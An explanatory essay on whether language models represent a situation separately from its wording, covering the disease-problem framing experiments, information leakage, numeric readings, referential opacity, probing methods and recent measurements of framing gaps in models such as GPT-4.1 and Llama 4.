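# Do language models represent a situation separately from how it is described?

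## What does it mean to separate a situation from its description?

A framing effect is a change in a judgment or choice that follows a change in wording, when the situation described stays the same. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people for more than four decades. Researchers now look for them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask these systems for advice and increasingly let them make decisions. When a model's answer changes with the wording, the model may be representing only the sentences and not the situation they describe, but the changed answer alone doesn't prove this.

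The most famous framing experiment is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease "which is expected to kill 600 people", and to pick one of two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read about them in terms of deaths.

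| | Gain wording (152 people) | Loss wording (155 people) | What happens to the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure program | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 200 live, 400 die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% chose it | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die |

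The last column is the same for both wordings. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so the two sure programs have the same outcome, and the two gambles match for the same reason. Every option also has the same expected number of survivors, since a one-third chance of saving all 600 people gives an average of 200. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical", though some researchers doubt that the wordings are quite equivalent. Support for the sure program was still 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths, and Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Each person saw only one version, so the 50 points are a difference between groups and don't show that any individual gave contradictory answers.

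Their explanation is that people value outcomes relative to a starting point. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and each further death hurts a little less. The square root has roughly this shape, so we can use it to estimate the values, leaving aside the way people also distort probabilities, which the full theory includes. Under the gain wording, the sure program has a value of √200, about 14.1, and the gamble a third of √600, about 8.2, so people prefer the sure program. Under the loss wording, the sure program has a loss of √400, which is 20, and the gamble two thirds of √600, about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The preference reverses because the wording moves the starting point from everyone dead to everyone alive.

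### Situation, description and frame

Tversky and Kahneman define a decision problem by the options, their possible outcomes, and the probabilities that connect the two. A *situation* consists of these elements and any other facts that a text reports. A *description* is one text that presents a situation. The *frame* consists of the features of a description that could change while the situation stayed the same, such as using "saved" instead of "die", or telling a story in the third person instead of the first.

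The word "frame" can mean the way a problem is described or, as in the 1981 paper, the decision-maker's own conception of the problem. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls these "frames in communication" and "frames in thought". The distinction matters for language models because anyone can read the prompt, but it is harder to find out how the network represents it. From here on, "frame" always refers to a feature of the text.

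*Equivalence framing* states the same facts in logically equivalent words. Druckman's examples are 5% unemployment and 95% employment, and Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, adds changes of scale, such as quoting a figure per day or per year. *Emphasis framing* stresses some true features of a situation over others. For example, one description of a Ku Klux Klan rally may stress free speech and another public safety, and both may be accurate. Someone who changes their mind between these descriptions has not obviously made a mistake, because each raises a consideration that the other leaves in the background. A change of mind between 5% unemployment and 95% employment is harder to justify, because both figures state the same fact.

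The line between redescribing a situation and changing it is not always sharp in work on language models. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on retellings that it describes as preserving the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". This is at least emphasis framing, and a reader could reasonably object that the second phrase omits the fact that the ideology is harmful.

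With these terms, *framing invariance* has a short formal statement. Write S(d) for the situation that a description d picks out, and R(d) for the response to d. Then, for any two descriptions d and d′:

if S(d) = S(d′), then R(d) = R(d′).

Equivalently, there is a function g such that R(d) = g(S(d)), so the text affects R(d) only through the situation it describes. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so for them R(d) is best read as the probabilities of the possible answers.

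The condition requires a model to give the same response to the same situation however it is described, but it doesn't specify what should happen when the situation changes. A model that answered "the sure program" to every question would satisfy it. Any test for framing effects therefore needs a companion test for *over-invariance*, which is giving the same judgment even though the situation has changed in a way that matters.

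Economists have a formal model with the same structure. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of alternatives and f is the frame, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. The function c(A, f) gives the chosen alternative. Invariance means that c(A, f) = c(A, g) for any two frames f and g, and a framing effect is any departure from this, as when voters favour the candidate listed first on the ballot. Salant and Rubinstein warn that the same notation can describe cases where f is relevant. If a matchmaker must choose a husband from A for a woman f, the choice should depend on f, so f is not a frame. Someone must therefore decide which information is relevant before applying the model, and the same is true of S(d) above.

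Invariance also doesn't show that a decision-maker has a wording-free record of the situation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes two mechanisms that would produce it. One is a canonical representation: the decision-maker converts every version of a problem into a standard form, for instance by always counting survivors, and only then evaluates it. The other is linear scoring, which needs no conversion. Suppose the sure program saved 250 people instead of 200. Someone who scores options by expected lives gives the sure program 250 and the gamble 200 under the gain wording, and −350 and −400 under the loss wording. The sure program scores 50 higher under both wordings, even though this person never converted deaths into survivors.

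People do build such records for some purposes. The same paper points out that listeners quickly recode what they hear into an abstract form that no longer distinguishes the active voice from the passive. It adds that people do not automatically recode the options in a decision this way. Whether language models do anything similar, and whether they do it when making decisions, is a question about their internal workings.

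### How a language model gets from a text to an answer

A language model takes in a text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. The software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes all the lists through a long series of computations, the *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the list at the final token to assign a probability to every possible next token. After "If Program C is adopted, 400 people will", the token "die" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write longer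 text, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose a prompt describes the disease problem and ends with an instruction to answer A or B. The model's choice depends on the probabilities of two tokens, say 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B". Any information in the text that affects the choice must pass through the layers to the last position before the model answers. If the software picks the answer at random according to those probabilities, the same prompt will produce "A" on some runs and "B" on others.

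Language models are convenient experimental subjects because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A researcher can give both versions of the disease problem to the same model hundreds of times without one answer affecting the next, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had to give each version to a separate group of people.

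An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, with thousands of entries in a large model. Researchers often use "representation" to mean the same thing, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does so explicitly. This usage makes some claims sound stronger than they are. Saying that a property is present "in the model's representations" may mean only that one could work it out from the numbers.

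The usual tool for working it out is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher trains separately from the model. The researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each one with the property of interest (the sure program saves a majority, or it doesn't), and fits a list of weights w and a constant b. For a new activation a, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds b:

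score = w · a + b.

A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. The weights w also define a direction in activation space, which researchers can add or remove to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The probe's only input is the activations, so if it does well on prompts it was not trained on, the activations must contain information that correlates with the label.

A probe may succeed by detecting particular words rather than the concept. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and check how well a probe can learn those labels. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the meaningful ones, its success is very little evidence about the concept. Framing studies have a similar problem. If every training prompt about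 survivors contains the word "saved", a probe for survival may only detect that word, and it will then fail on a prompt about deaths.

A *reasoning model* is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, whereas a *conversational model* typically answers more directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and found that their risky choices formed two clusters, one of reasoning models (including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and one of conversational models (including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Some models can do both, and in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had to switch off a thinking step in Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all their models would answer directly.

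The difference matters here because what a reasoning model writes while working through a problem becomes part of the text it is processing. It can write "400 deaths means 200 survivors" and then decide with both wordings in its context. That would be a kind of canonical representation, though it would be in the text as well as in the activations.

### Encoding, separating and using

Suppose a model has just read the loss version of the disease problem. Three different claims about it are easy to run together.

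The model *encodes* the situation if its activations contain the relevant facts, such as that 200 of the 600 people would survive under the sure program. It encodes the situation *apart from the frame* if the activations represent those facts in the same way whether the text describes 200 people saved or 400 dead. It *uses* the situation if its decision depends on that encoding, so that changing the encoding would change the choice.

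A model can encode a situation without separating it from its description. For example, it could store "200 saved" and "400 dead" along unrelated directions, even when both describe the same outcome. A probe trained on either wording would work well on prompts with that wording, but the model would have no shared representation of the outcome. To check for a shared representation, researchers can train a probe on one wording and test it on the other.

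A model that represents a situation separately from its description may not use that representation. It might represent the outcomes the same way however they are worded, yet still base its choice on the word "die". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the general point with a pond. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into the water, someone with the right apparatus could recover the word from the ripples. It would not follow that the pond represents the word, let alone uses it.

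Information that can be read from a real network's activations does not always influence its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's parent, meaning the broader item it falls under, could be read from the activations of all four models tested. When the researchers intervened on the directions they had found, two Llama models responded fairly strongly, but the predictions of Qwen3 14B often hardly changed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this pattern and its reverse in a vision model that counts objects. Probes could read the count from certain positions in the final layer, but replacing the activations there did not change the answer. At the matching positions in middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

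So evidence that a model uses information has to come from intervention. In an *activation swap*, a researcher replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another and checks whether the output changes. Another approach is to remove the information a probe has found and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind showing that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task. However, a swap can show that a position matters without showing what information it carries, and if the two runs differed in both facts and wording, either could be responsible for the change. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly list use as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity, and they treat all four as matters of degree.

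The later claims do not all imply the earlier ones, since a model could base its decision on a record that is thoroughly tied to the frame. Behaviour alone also cannot settle whether any of the three is true. The 1986 paper showed that linear scoring can keep choices steady without a common record. A model with a common record can still change its answer if the wording also influences the choice directly. Millière and Buckner observe that a model can pass a test without having the competence being tested, and can make errors despite having it. A changed answer in a framing experiment is ambiguous for this reason.

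### Flip rates and the noise floor

The basic measure of the behaviour is the *flip rate*, which Hwang and colleagues define as the share of cases in which the decision differs between the original and the reframed prompt. Measuring it takes some care, because a model can also give different answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 100 dilemmas with two possible verdicts each, then runs the identical prompts again, and 8 verdicts differ. That 8% is the *noise floor*. The researcher then retells each dilemma in a new frame, and 25 verdicts differ from the first run. The flip rate is 25%, but some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, so the frame accounts for roughly 17 points. Subtraction gives only a rough answer because the frame may change some of the same verdicts that would have changed by chance. If only 9 verdicts had changed after the retelling, there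 would be no good reason to think the frame had any effect.

Published noise floors do not always follow this method. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in personal conflicts from an internet forum. They report a noise floor of 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, but trivial edits to the stories changed only 8.2% of its verdicts, which taken literally would mean the model was more consistent when a story was edited than when it was left unchanged.

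The puzzle arises because the paper measures its noise floor and its flip rate differently. The noise floor is the share of cases in which three runs of the same prompt were not unanimous. The flip rate compares one new verdict with the most common of the three original verdicts, which is much more stable than a single verdict. The same amount of noise produces different figures under these measures. Suppose a model with two possible verdicts departs from its usual one at random 5% of the time. Three runs will fail to agree in 14.3% of cases, two single runs will differ in 9.5%, and one new run will differ from the majority of three in only 5.7%.

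On that basis, the 8.2% might include a small real effect of the edits even though it is below the stated floor. Changing the narrative point of view flipped 27.0% of DeepSeek's verdicts, which is about twice the stated floor and too many to attribute to chance by any of these measures.

Rerunning the same prompt measures only randomness. A stricter comparison uses a paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the frame. Hwang and colleagues found that retellings worded to reflect particular values flipped 39.9% of decisions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while plain paraphrases flipped 18.0%. More vivid wording flipped 17.4%, compared with 18.5% for its paraphrases. Judged by flip rate alone, vivid wording affected this model no more than paraphrasing did. Chandramouli and Gernand make the same comparison in their version of the disease problem. Their paraphrases keep both the numbers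 and the gain or loss wording, while their mirrored versions switch that wording.

Flip rates also ignore how much the probabilities change. If the probability of answer A falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the decision counts as flipped, but if it falls from 0.95 to 0.60, it does not. Hwang and colleagues therefore also add up the absolute changes in the two answers' probabilities, which gives 0.04 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, and they count a total of 0.3 or more as a large shift. Under the value-tinted retellings, 39.9% of Llama's decisions flipped, and 30.5% flipped with a large shift. Under paraphrase, 18.0% flipped but only 3.9% did so with a large shift, so most of those flips were in decisions that were already close.

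Studies of gain and loss wording often report a gap instead of a flip rate. The gap is the percentage choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under the loss wording. For Tversky and Kahneman's students, it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. To estimate the gap for a model, researchers repeat each prompt many times. Ge and colleagues used 10 runs and found that using 50 changed the results little, while Chandramouli and Gernand used 30. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. If a new wording switches the choice to the sure option in 10 of 100 dilemmas and away from it in another 10, the flip rate is 20% and the gap is zero.

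## When do two descriptions describe the same situation?

Framing invariance requires matching responses only if the two descriptions present the same situation, that is, if S(d) = S(d′). A researcher therefore has to decide whether they do before counting a changed answer as a framing effect. If the rewording altered a fact that matters, the model should change its answer, and a researcher who missed the alteration would count a correct change as an error and an incorrect unchanged answer as a success.

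Researchers have used several standards for deciding whether two descriptions describe the same situation. The most common is *logical equivalence*, which requires each description to be true whenever the other is. An 85% survival rate and a 15% mortality rate meet this standard. *Information equivalence* requires both wordings to give the listener the same relevant information. For moral dilemmas, a natural standard is that the two descriptions agree on everything that should affect the verdict.

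These standards can conflict. Suppose two versions of a story about a shortage of hospital beds differ only in whether a patient is named Ann or Beth. They are not logically equivalent, because one could be true and the other false, but hardly anyone would think the name should decide who gets the bed. A listener can also learn different things from two logically equivalent wordings, and much of the dispute about framing effects in people is about such cases.

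### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence is the wrong standard for judging whether a framing effect is irrational. They proposed information equivalence instead. Two frames are information equivalent when knowing which one the speaker chose gives the listener no information relevant to the decision.

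A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, as Sher and McKenzie (2008) argue in *Framing effects and rationality*. They accept that if A and B are logically equivalent, whatever follows from A also follows from B, so learning A alone should affect a decision exactly as learning B alone does. But they deny that this describes any real experiment, because a participant learns A from someone saying it. "The speaker said that the glass is half full" is not logically equivalent to "the speaker said that the glass is half empty", and speakers don't choose their words at random, so the choice of words can also give the listener information.

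A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a glass is at the halfway mark. If someone has been filling it, people call it "half full" 70% of the time and "half empty" the other 30%. If someone has been emptying it, the percentages are reversed. A listener who can't see the glass thinks at first that filling and emptying are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after hearing "half full" the listener should believe that someone was filling it with probability

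(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

After hearing "half empty", the probability is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3.

Both remarks report the same water level, but they justify different beliefs about how the water got there. What a listener should conclude also depends on their starting belief. A listener who initially thought there was only a 20% chance that the water reached that level by filling should raise that to about 37% after hearing "half full" and lower it to about 10% after hearing "half empty".

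The difference disappears if the listener watched the glass being filled, or if the speaker chose between the two phrases by tossing a coin. Assigning frames at random in an experiment is much like tossing a coin, so the frame carries no information. But participants usually don't know that the frame was chosen at random, and a language model that receives only the prompt lacks that information too. Both may reasonably interpret the wording as they would in ordinary speech.

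Sher and McKenzie tested whether people choose words in this way. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of the people whose die was mostly white reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of the people whose die was mostly black. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

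Listeners respond to this habit. In another experiment, participants were given one full glass and one empty glass. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other, then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Their answers to a later questionnaire showed they hadn't guessed what the experiment was about.

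Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie had people read that a research team was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases, and then describe the team to a supervisor. People were much more likely to report the brilliant team's successes than the hopeless team's. In an earlier experiment, participants gave a team a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. If speakers tend to describe good teams by their successes, those participants were responding sensibly to what the wording suggested.

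The choice between two equivalent descriptions can convey information even when neither contains numbers. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 people a report that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Participants were then asked which group was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% who didn't cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first phrasing and 35% after the second. Among everyone else, the figures were 51% and 29%.

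In a separate exercise, participants had to work out a journalist's beliefs from sentences of the same form. Those who did better were more likely to choose whichever group served as the standard in the report. A retelling that only swaps the order of two people in a comparison may therefore give readers new information.

Leakage is much less well established as an explanation of the disease problem. In unpublished experiments, Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the sure program does carry information about the speaker's preference.

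But people tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms whichever option they preferred, whereas the disease problem words both options as gains or both as losses. Leakage could explain the classic result only if this shared wording signalled that one option was better. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that nobody has shown this. Leakage is a good explanation when a description gives a single figure, such as the fat content of beef, but only a possible one when it compares a certain outcome with a gamble.

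Language models learn from human writing, so they may well have absorbed the same habits. If a model rates beef more highly when a prompt calls it "85% lean" instead of "15% fat", the higher rating could mean either that the model ignores that the figures match or that it draws the inference a careful human listener would draw.

### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

Another objection to the disease problem is that its two versions may not be logically equivalent as people read them. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that the arithmetic behind their equivalence assumes that "200" means exactly 200. But in ordinary English, people often use a number to mean "at least" that number. For example, someone who says they have $20 for a taxi isn't lying if they have $25.

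The "at least" reading would make the reversal in people's choices reasonable. Suppose a reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and expects about 250 to be saved. The sure program then beats the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If the same reader takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and expects about 450 of the 600 people to die, the sure program saves only about 150 and the gamble is better.

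Mandel tested this in a 2014 experiment with 147 participants, using a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. After choosing, participants reported how they had understood the number in the sure option. With the usual wording, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. With a fuller wording that accounted for all 600 people, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the share reading the number as a minimum fell to 24%. When both options were worded this fully, the frame had no effect on choices.

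Context also changed how people interpreted the number. When a different group learned that there were only 200 doses of a vaccine, 71% of those who read the gain wording took "200" to mean at most 200.

Other evidence casts doubt on these results as a complete explanation. In a related experiment, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the options. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option under the gain frame and 26% under the loss frame. With "exactly", 59% and 43% did, so the gap fell from 32 to 16 points. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson noted in *Exactly* (2013) that this reduction was not statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group, compared with about 38 in Mandel's, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". In a colleague's classroom version that also used "exactly", with 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option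 under the gain frame and 25% under the loss frame.

Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, describes a further objection, that Mandel's participants chose first and explained their reading afterwards, so some may have picked whichever reading made their choice look sensible. Yeo still thinks the evidence is strong enough to matter in medicine. A doctor who tells a patient only that 10 of 100 people die after a treatment may leave the patient thinking the number could be higher. The doctor can prevent this by adding "exactly" or by also giving the number who survive.

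The largest recent test, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), collected four choices from each of 1,697 American adults on problems about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. With the standard incomplete wording, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices under the gain frame and 47.5% under the loss frame. With complete wording, which stated what happened to everyone or everything at risk under both options, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 10.

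The remaining 10 points can't easily come from an "at least" reading, because a complete description accounts for everyone. The part of the framing effect that disappeared may not have come from that reading either. The simplest form of Mandel's hypothesis makes the same predictions as an account in which people respond to whether an option mentions only good outcomes, only bad ones, or both, and DeKay's choice data alone can't distinguish the two. Incomplete descriptions clearly enlarge the framing effect, but it's uncertain how much of that is due to how people read the numbers.

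Partly because of such disputes, Kahneman and Tversky came to prefer a more lenient standard, in which the decision-maker considers both versions and judges whether the differences are important enough to justify different choices. They reported that people who had given conflicting answers typically wished to be consistent, but they published no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite figures from a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch. Among participants who showed the framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said they should treat the two versions alike.

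McKenzie and colleagues also asked people about a patient whose doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. They showed the treatment's outcomes in a pie chart to make the equivalence obvious. Just over half of the participants still thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. The people who take the test also disagree about which standard to use, so asking them doesn't settle the question.

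### Two names for the same thing

A researcher might try to avoid these problems by replacing one expression with another that refers to the same thing. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) states the invariance requirement for "co-extensive" descriptions, which are roughly those that apply to the same things. In many sentences, such a replacement does not change whether the sentence is true. In the Greek myth, Oedipus married Jocasta, who was his mother, so it is also true that he married his mother.

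The swap fails if the sentence is about what Oedipus wanted. He wanted to marry Jocasta, but he didn't want to marry his mother, because he didn't know they were the same person. Philosophers call a position in a sentence *referentially opaque* if replacing an expression there with another for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Verbs such as "believe", "want", "know" and "intend" often create these positions, because what follows the verb conveys how someone thinks of a thing as well as which thing it is.

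Bart Geurts, a philosopher of language, has used a similar substitution to argue that the two wordings of the disease problem differ in meaning. He puts "It's good that" in front of each description of the sure program, which produces one sentence in which 200 rescues are good and another in which 400 deaths are good. These sentences seem to contradict each other, even though they differ only in clauses that are supposed to be equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues, who report the argument, doubt that a difference in meaning is enough to justify different choices unless it also gives the listener different information. That objection seems right for the disease problem, in which the reader has to choose a program and nobody's attitude is part of the story. It doesn't apply to a story about what a character believed, because swapping the descriptions there can change a fact.

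Opacity also makes meaning harder to learn from text. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model with the same design as GPT-2 on an artificial language of logical formulas. In the first version, an expression such as "true and not false" had the same value wherever it occurred. Using a probe on the model's activations, they could tell whether two new formulas had the same value with 98.8% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). In the second version, the surrounding formula could reverse an expression's value, and accuracy fell to 79.9%.

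When Wu and colleagues turned to English, they found no good evidence that two early models, BERT and the largest GPT-2, represented referential opacity. Both are far weaker than current systems, so we can infer little from the result about what models can do now. The study still provides a specific test, which is whether a model distinguishes a harmless change of name from one that alters what a character thinks.

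### Actions under a description

Opacity matters in ethics because people judge an action partly by the intention behind it. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. He is moving his arm up and down, working a pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people in the house. On Anscombe's view, these are four descriptions of one action, and an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. If the man doesn't know about the poison, he is intentionally refilling the tank but not intentionally poisoning anybody.

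Suppose one version of a dilemma describes a man's action as "refilling the tank" and another describes it as "poisoning the family". Both descriptions are true, but unless the text also reports what he knew, the second will lead most readers to think he meant to kill. If a model's answer condemns him only in the second version, the difference reflects an ordinary inference about his intentions and should not be counted as a pure effect of wording.

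Anscombe raised a further difficulty in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). Kant had proposed testing an action by asking whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. But any principle has to describe the action somehow. Lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding can be described as telling a lie or as telling a lie to save a life, and a person might be willing to have everyone lie to save lives but not to have everyone lie. Kant's test can't be applied until someone has chosen the relevant description, and it doesn't provide a way to choose one.

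The moral standard of sameness has the same gap, because a researcher needs a view about what is morally relevant to say that two descriptions agree on all of it, and moral theories disagree about this. For example, suppose a doctor kills one patient in one story and lets the patient die in another, with the same number of survivors in each. Someone who judges actions purely by their outcomes may regard the difference as unimportant, while many other people think it matters a great deal. If a researcher scores a change in the model's verdict between these stories as a framing error, the score depends on a moral theory that there may be good reason to reject. This standard is safer when used only for changes that are irrelevant on every serious moral view, such as the name of the street where the events take place.

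### A checklist for rewordings

The following questions help to judge whether an experiment changed the frame alone.

1. Could one version be true while the other is false? This covers the options, outcomes and probabilities, and also who did what to whom.
2. Could readers take the numbers differently? Writing "exactly", or accounting for everyone affected, makes this less likely.
3. Could the choice of words tell readers something relevant? A report that "10% failed" may suggest that failures are unusually common. Giving the usual rate in both versions removes that particular hint.
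4. Does one version bring forward a consideration that the other leaves in the background?
5. Does the change replace a phrase after a verb such as "believed", "wanted" or "intended", or otherwise suggest a different intention?
6. Would any serious moral view treat the change as relevant?

If the answer to all six is no, the rewording is as close to pure equivalence framing as ordinary prose allows. If only the fourth answer is yes, it is emphasis framing, and a changed response is weaker evidence of a mistake. If any other answer is yes, the situation may have changed, at least as readers understand it. A researcher can check this by giving each version to fresh readers and asking them what happens in it, without first asking them to make a choice, which they might then want to defend. For a model, this means asking in a new conversation.

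Here is an invented story for testing the questions. Mara, a technician, wants to close the fountain's supply pipe, and does so. The same pipe also supplies the clinic, which loses its water, cancels exactly 5 of its 20 appointments and keeps exactly 15. Should Mara's employer discipline her?

Suppose one rewording reverses the last two figures, so that the clinic "keeps exactly 15 of its 20 appointments and cancels exactly 5". The facts and Mara's aim are the same. Putting the 15 first might slightly suggest that the writer thinks the damage is small, but the reader still has both figures. This is equivalence framing, and the order of the figures would not justify a model disciplining Mara in one version but not in the other.

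Another rewording contains the same facts and figures as the original, but it opens with the clinic losing its water and cancelling appointments, and only the last sentence says that Mara wanted to close the fountain's supply pipe. Because the harm now comes first and Mara's aim last, the answer to the fourth question is yes. Some readers will judge Mara more harshly because the harm is more prominent, and it is harder to say that they are wrong to give it more weight.

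A further rewording makes a smaller change to the text: "Mara, a technician, wants to close the clinic's supply pipe, and does so. It is also the fountain's supply pipe." The two phrases still refer to the same pipe, and the clinic still cancels 5 appointments. But because the swapped phrase comes after "wants", Mara now intends to cut off a clinic's water. Her intention is a fact about the situation, so a model that judged her no more harshly would show over-invariance.

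## Do models' choices change when only the wording changes?

Researchers were looking for framing effects in language models before ChatGPT existed. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested one of OpenAI's early models on classic psychology experiments. Some were choices between gambles, based on the work in which Kahneman and Tversky first described several biases in how people handle risk. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases tested, including a framing effect. Its preferences changed depending on whether the problem presented the outcomes as gains or losses.

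The disease problem gave a similar result. According to *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), GPT-3 picked the gamble 11.3% of the time when the options were described in terms of people saved and 60.0% when they were described in terms of people dying. That 49-percentage-point gap is almost the same as the 50-point gap among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

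The match is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3 may well have read the disease problem, and discussions of how people answer it, during training. Binz and Schulz raised this worry about their own materials and found that small edits to famous problems could make the model answer incorrectly. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which cards to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number on its other side. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7. When the prompt listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it answered A and K. The order of the cards doesn't affect the solution, so GPT-3's correct answer seems to have depended on the familiar text.

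GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. But the concern that a model may have memorised the problems also applies to newer models, which were trained on even more text.

### A sure option or a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand ran the recent experiment closest to the disease problem. They wrote four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, 600 people, $600,000, 600 units or 600 hectares are at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

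In some runs the model saw only the scenario. In others it could first open at most two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the gap between the two wordings, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
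| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option much less often under the loss wording. Most of these gaps shrank with cards, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points.

Most of the cards counted against the gamble. On some cards, for example, the gamble's effects came later or its failure harmed more people. The design therefore doesn't show that reading more about the options makes a model less dependent on the wording. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so a general push towards safety would mainly raise the figure under the loss wording. The gap between the wordings would then close even if the models were as sensitive to the frame as before. The prompt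 format also differed, because models answered in two steps with cards and in one step without them.

The large gaps that remained are more informative, and GPT-4o-mini's gap on the reserve fund is especially clear. With cards available, it chose the safe option in all 90 runs when the prompt described $200,000 as preserved, and in 19 of 90 when it described $400,000 as lost. Reading the amounts as "at least $200,000" and "at least $400,000" probably can't explain this, because one card gives the amount kept and another gives the amount lost. When GPT-4o-mini could open four cards, it opened each of these in more than 85% of runs, so in most of those runs both amounts were in the text before it chose.

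Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option in 69% of the gain scenarios and 49% of the loss scenarios. However, the students read the outbreak and fund scenarios only in gain wording and the storm and wildfire scenarios only in loss wording, so the difference could come partly from the topics.

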